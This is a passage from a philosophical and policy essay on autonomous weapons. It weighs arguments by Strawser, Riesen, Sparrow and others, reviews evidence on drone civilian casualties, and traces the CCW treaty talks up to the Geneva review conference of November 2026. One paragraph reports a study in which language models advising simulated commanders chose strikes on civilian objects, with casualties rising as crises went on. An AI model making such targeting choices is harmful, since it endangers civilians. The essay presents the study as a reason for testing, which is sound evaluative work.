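Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk does not obviously support using autonomous weapons either, because a drone operator in Nevada is already about as safe as a combatant can be. Erich Riesen, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, tried to solve this problem in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, by extending the principle from lethal risk to moral and psychological risk. He argued that a state should not unnecessarily expose its troops to trauma, depression or guilt, just as it should not unnecessarily risk their lives. If an autonomous weapon complies with the laws of war as well as the average weapon under human control, it achieves the same thing without the moral and psychological harm, so the state is obliged to use it. Unlike Arkin's argument, Riesen's does not require the weapon to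 be any better for civilians. He admitted that other objections might outweigh this duty, and concluded that states should continue developing the weapons and not ban them yet.

Riesen uses "moral risk" to mean the risk of becoming culpable. He imagines a drone strike on a house that contains three terrorist leaders and three civilians. Either a single commander decides, or a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders votes in secret. Even if both would make the same mistake, Riesen prefers the panel, because he thinks that blame, like pain, is worse when one person bears a lot of it than when many people each bear a little. If, for illustration, the badness of blame were the square of each person's share, one commander with 11 units of blame would bear 121 units of badness, while eleven panel members with one unit each would bear 11 in total. Autonomous weapons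 would similarly spread blame among designers, testers, regulators and commanders.

Operators do suffer psychological harm, and sparing them is a good reason to use a machine that is otherwise no worse. The argument about blame is less convincing. People who have wrongly killed a civilian have no obvious claim to a smaller share of the blame, which may also make them less careful. Riesen replies that sharing blame cannot change how the machine behaves, but it could change how thoroughly engineers test the machine and how readily commanders launch it. The panel in his own example votes on an ordinary drone strike, so a state can also spread blame without autonomous weapons.

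### Whom to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, had worried about the opposite problem, that there would be nobody to blame. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would have committed a war crime. But the aircraft learns from experience, so its programmers could not predict what it would do, and its commander did not control its choice. Nobody can punish the aircraft because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and that an army without such a person treats its enemies like vermin. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them.

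Simpson and Müller think that child soldiers show the reverse. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children in central Africa, and he and his lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who can't do it competently is negligent, like letting a learner driver take the car out alone. Officers and politicians who deploy an unreliable machine are responsible in the same way.

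They accept that a smaller gap remains. If an engineer builds a bridge to the right standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Similarly, a weapon as reliable as morality requires may kill a civilian even when its commander uses it as intended. This doesn't seem worse than the present, since soldiers also make blameless mistakes. In 2016 Sparrow conceded that some autonomous weapons then in development would probably have no agency of their own, and so might only carry out the intentions of the people who launched them. The responsibility gap therefore gives states a reason to test and license the weapons, but it does not defeat a duty to use those that pass.

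### Reasons and respect

Strawser's 2015 paper with Purves and Jenkins raised two further objections. One was that moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules, so a machine that follows rules will always lack it. Riesen answers that the machine does not have to make moral judgments, because people can decide in advance what counts as surrender or how much harm to civilians is acceptable. Only testing can show whether the machine applies their decisions reliably.

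The other objection would hold even if the machine made no mistakes. The three philosophers argued that people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons because it has no beliefs or desires. They compared it to a sociopath who obeys the rules of war without caring about them. Two of them, Purves and Jenkins, later acknowledged the argument's main weakness. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), which they wrote with Skerker, points out that a machine cannot act for the wrong reasons either, which would be an improvement if most soldiers killed from evil motives. Civilians also have little reason to care about a soldier's motives if they are more likely to survive the machine, and the 2015 paper treated the objection as *pro tanto*, so that much better results could outweigh it.

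In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in holding that even in war one must treat an enemy as a person. He objects that when a machine selects the target, in a sense nobody decides that this person should die. He recognizes the difficulty that a missile officer doesn't know who is at the coordinates either, and that a mine kills whoever steps on it, so he appeals to convention. Mutilating a corpse, for example, is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, although the dead feel nothing. Sparrow cites a survey to show that many people are hostile to letting robots kill. He admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but thinks it strong enough to justify a treaty against them.

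Jenkins and Purves, in a reply also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), deny that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in the attitude their use conveys. They think that if a state may send soldiers but expects autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians, sending the weapons is consistent with respect. According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow responded that it is a mistake to look only at the civilians spared, because using the weapons may still deny the humanity of the people they target. He is right that these are different people, but then the insult to enemy combatants, whom the state may kill by other means, has to outweigh the lives of civilians, which is hard to believe. Simpson and Müller also expect the sense of insult to fade as robots become familiar, and note that hardly anyone now thinks artillery disrespectful.

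Skerker and colleagues object to autonomous weapons for a different reason. They argue that soldiers who join up permit attacks only by combatants who can understand the value of a human life, and that a commander cannot pass this permission on to a machine. This argument relies on the moral equality of combatants, which McMahan and Strawser reject. McMahan and Strawser hold that liability does not come from any agreement, so the terms of an agreement cannot limit it. The objection may trouble a follower of Walzer, but it does not affect Strawser's argument.

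### Machines that need not kill

Wood grants Arkin's claims about what machines can do and concludes that the machines should not be lethal. A machine that aims better than any soldier, and can move closer because no one dies if it is destroyed, can stop an enemy by shooting him in the knee. If wounding him is enough to win, the principle of necessity forbids killing him. Wood also appeals to Article 35 of the First Additional Protocol, which bans weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering", and to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which held that it is enough to disable the enemy's soldiers. Where killing is necessary, the machine can request permission from a person.

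A man with a shattered knee may still bleed to death or throw a grenade. Wood accepts that some of the wounded will die and that a lethal weapon would be lawful if it gave enough military advantage, but he holds that a state must demonstrate that advantage before using the weapon. His proposal about permission is weaker. A machine in air combat may have no time to request it, so he lets the operator give blanket permission to use whatever force the machine determines is appropriate. This is very close to what a commander already does when launching an autonomous weapon.

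Riesen uses the same facts to argue for the machines. Soldiers can seldom disarm an enemy without great danger to themselves, so they are seldom obliged to try, but a robot has no life to lose. The engineer John Canning imagined a robot that would take a combatant's rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces. Riesen concedes that a remotely controlled robot would have the same advantage, so this part of his case does not favour autonomy. If machines can do what Arkin hopes, a state's duty may be to use them to disable the enemy, possibly by remote control. If they cannot get close enough or aim well enough to do that, it is harder to believe that they will be safer for nearby civilians.

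## The record of use and the campaign for a ban, 2012 to 2026

Most of these arguments assume that the weapon harms civilians no more than the alternative would. There is some evidence on this for remotely piloted aircraft, but it conflicts.

### Do the weapons spare civilians?

Defenders of drones often cited a comparison by the political scientist Avery Plaw, which Scott Shane reported in The New York Times in *The Moral Case for Drones* (2012). Plaw used four estimates of the civilian share of deaths from CIA drone strikes in Pakistan: 4, 6, 17 and 20 per cent. Civilians made up 46 per cent of the dead when the Pakistani army attacked militants on the ground in the same region, 41 per cent in Israel's targeted killings, which used various weapons, and from about 33 to more than 80 per cent in conventional wars of the previous two decades.

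Plaw admitted that he was comparing different kinds of warfare. The estimates also relied largely on press reports from a region that few reporters could enter, and on someone's judgment of which of the dead were militants. A low civilian share does not mean few civilian deaths. Two civilians are 50 per cent of the dead if a strike also kills two militants, but 20 per cent if it kills eight. The baseline is also doubtful, since the CIA is unlikely to have sent the Pakistani army if it had lacked drones.

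Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the American military, made a closer comparison and got the opposite result. He used classified records of air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as one by a manned aircraft. He and Sarah Holewinski, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, discussed the finding in *Changing of the Guard* (2013) and pointed to gaps in the training of drone crews.

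This is nearly the comparison needed to test Strawser's argument, because it covers drones and jets in the same war under the same command. If Lewis is right, flying remotely reduced the crews' ability to discriminate, and the third step of Strawser's argument was false in Afghanistan that year. But outsiders cannot check the records. Drones may have had harder missions, or a few bad strikes may account for much of the difference. If training was the cause, an air force can improve the training, and the duty to use drones would then apply again.

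In Ukraine the weapons are mostly small drones whose operators watch the target through the drone's camera until impact. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reported in June 2025 that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 since the invasion of February 2022. In January 2026 it reported that they had killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 and 1,528 in 2024, a rise of 120 per cent in total casualties. The mission did not compare drones with artillery, so its figures do not show how many of these people shells would have killed. They also do not separate drones that steer themselves over the last stretch from those that a person flies all the way.

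Good cameras did not protect these civilians, and in some places they made matters worse. In May 2025, the UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces in Kherson had deliberately hunted civilians with drones, and called this the crime against humanity of murder. The extra time that Strawser expected a safe operator to have helps civilians only if the operator wants to spare them.

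In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall tested AI that advises human commanders by having three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1) choose targets over several turns in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average civilian casualty value of the models' strikes also rose as a crisis went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

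Drinkall compared the models with each other, not with officers facing the same choices. All three were general-purpose models that nobody had trained for the task, and newer models have since replaced them. His results are a good reason to test a model before a headquarters relies on it, but they are little help in judging a weapon as simple as the Harpy. None of this evidence measures the harm done by weapons that select their own targets, so the risk they would pose to civilians, which Simpson and Müller call r2, remains unknown.

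### From a ban to a treaty in two parts

The campaign against autonomous weapons wanted a ban before armies had the weapons, so it did not wait for casualty figures. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers was a precedent. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, adopted it before anyone had used the lasers in war.

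In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called on states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It argued that machines could not make the judgments that discrimination and proportionality require, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they did. It also argued that a machine's lack of emotions, which Arkin considered an advantage, removes a restraint, since compassion sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians and a dictator's troops may refuse to fire on their own people. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

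States took the subject to the CCW that year. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal group of governmental experts followed.

The United States gave that group its version of the humanitarian argument in a 2018 working paper on the benefits of autonomy. The paper listed munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that shows commanders where civilians are, weapons that home in on their targets, and, in line with Arkin's argument, robots that reduce the need to fire at once in self-defence. A person can still choose every target when using the first two, so they support automation in general rather than autonomous weapons.

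Opponents of the weapons also changed their demands. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people. It proposed regulating the rest by limiting their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the situations in which armies use them. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, likewise asks for a treaty that combines prohibitions with rules. A weapon like the Harpy could remain lawful under such a treaty.

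Support grew quickly in the last year before the CCW's review conference. In September 2025, Brazil told the experts' group on behalf of 42 states that its draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, the disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, on 29 October 2026 to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

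The experts' group adopted its "elements" in September. The elements define autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, excluding cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. Under the elements, responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of human command. States should also limit the types of target and the duration and area of operation, be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and guard against bias in the data and operators' tendency to trust the machine too much.

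Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged this sufficient to start negotiations, though it said the text understated the group's progress. The ICRC complained that the group had only confirmed general principles of existing law. A prohibition on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not appear in the final text.

### Geneva, November 2026

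The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what the experts should do next. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had already asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within a year. Their proposal specified no prohibitions, as Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, pointed out, but built on the September elements. The United States wanted a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the risk to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. 日本時事新聞 sets the proposals beside the outcome:

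| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature is open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

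A large majority wanted a binding instrument. The most exact count comes from the campaign itself, in the midweek headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that puts the number at "nearly 100", and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian as reporting more than 100. The CCW has 128 parties, but it decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

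Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate changed after that. By Friday afternoon the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. It then became a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

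The United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but Løvold reports that Russia was the one that refused the word. The conference's final document does not name the objectors or give their reasons. It records that the parties failed to adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure.

On 21 November the parties adopted a mandate for the experts to draw up an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The experts will consider whether that law needs codifying or developing, and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They meet next from 1 to 5 March 2027 and must report to the parties' meeting in 2028.

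The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Under the 2023 mandate, the experts were to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and now they are to write the instrument itself. This is a small step, and Russia or the United States can still stop the instrument from becoming binding.

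Stop Killer Robots (2026) had argued in August that the majority could instead use Article 8 of the CCW, under which a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree to a proposal for one. The campaign counted 66 parties among the states then ready to negotiate. States could also write a treaty outside the CCW. Either way, several of the countries whose weapons most worry them would probably not join.

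### What a duty implies for a ban

A state can accept Strawser's conclusion and still support a ban on autonomous weapons, as he did in 2010. The two positions conflict only when remote control fails. If the invader at the bridge jams the radio link, the commander can send either a jet, with its 2 per cent risk to the pilot, or a drone that finds the bridge by itself. If the drone would kill no more civilians than the jet, the pilot's risk is again unnecessary. Strawser would then have to conclude that the commander must send the drone, unless he could show that autonomous weapons are unjust in themselves.

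T. X. Hammes, a retired American marine colonel, argued in *Autonomous Weapons Are the Moral Choice* (2023) that a force whose weapons must wait for a human decision will lose to one whose weapons need not. In his view, a democracy that insists on human control is also making a moral choice, because it condemns its own people to fight at a disadvantage. Hammes goes further than Strawser because he is concerned with avoiding defeat, not only a pilot's death. His argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a ban has no downside. But it doesn't show that the weapons will distinguish combatants from civilians well, and an aggressor can make the same argument to its own generals.

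The duty to civilians requires using an autonomous weapon only if it is safer for them than every feasible alternative. Until someone shows that a weapon meets this condition, the duty does not apply, and a state that gives up autonomous weapons today wrongs no civilian. But if a weapon met the condition in twenty years, a permanent ban would make armies keep using weapons that killed more civilians.

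How far a ban would conflict with a duty to use autonomous weapons depends on what the treaty prohibits. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is compatible with the duty, because nobody can show that a weapon is safer if nobody can predict what it will do. A ban on targeting people conflicts with the duty more, but it covers the case in which McMahan thought machines were most likely to fail, where fighters dress as civilians, and it still allows attacks on ships, aircraft and radars. A ban on development, which Human Rights Watch demanded in 2012, is the hardest to reconcile with a duty that applies only if the weapons are shown to be safer, since it would stop engineers from producing the evidence that could show this.

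A review clause would help only if states could use it. If relaxing the ban required consensus, one state could keep the ban in place indefinitely, just as one state could keep the word "negotiate" out of the mandate. With an expiry date, supporters of the ban would have to get it renewed. That seems fairer to the civilians whom a better weapon might save, but it would also give armies a date to prepare for.

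Someone must also set the standard the weapon has to meet. Riesen asked only for average compliance with the laws of war, and the September elements mostly restate those laws. The philosopher Linda Eggert argues in *Handle with Care* (2022) that legal compliance is too low a standard, because the laws of war permit killing that is morally wrong. On McMahan's view, for instance, an aggressor's machine could comply with every rule of conduct and still wrong each defending soldier it killed.

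Eggert's argument shows that a weapon's being lawful is not enough to establish that we ought to use it. It does not show that a state should prefer soldiers who fall even further short of the moral standard. If soldiers would kill six civilians in a justified attack and a machine would kill four, it would be odd to reject the machine because a morally perfect one would kill none. Simpson and Müller require the risk to be as low as is technologically feasible, which is stricter than the law but does not demand perfection.

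These duties belong to states with a just cause, but a treaty must also govern states without one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defender would kill 60 civilians in a war without autonomous weapons and 40 with them. The aggressor would kill 100 without them and 160 with them, because it could attack in places where its soldiers would have refused to.

| Invented example | Killed by the defender | Killed by the aggressor | Total |
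|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No ban | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Both obey a ban | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Only the defender obeys | 60 | 160 | 220 |

On these figures, the ban saves 40 lives if both sides obey it and leads to 20 more deaths if only the defender does, so it is worth having if the chance that the aggressor obeys is greater than one in three. The defender may have a duty to use the weapons in the first row and an equally good reason to agree to the second. These are consistent because the defender gives up a means of sparing 20 civilians in return for a restraint on the aggressor that spares 60.

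Hammes would say that the third row is the realistic one, and the votes of October 2026 give him some support. But a treaty's effect on a defender depends on its form. Under Article 7 of the CCW, a protocol binds its parties only towards one another and towards outsiders that accept and apply it. A party attacked by a state that had stayed out could therefore use autonomous weapons lawfully, if the protocol had let it develop and keep them. By contrast, the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the CCW after consensus had failed there too, forbids its parties to use mines "under any circumstances", whatever the enemy does.
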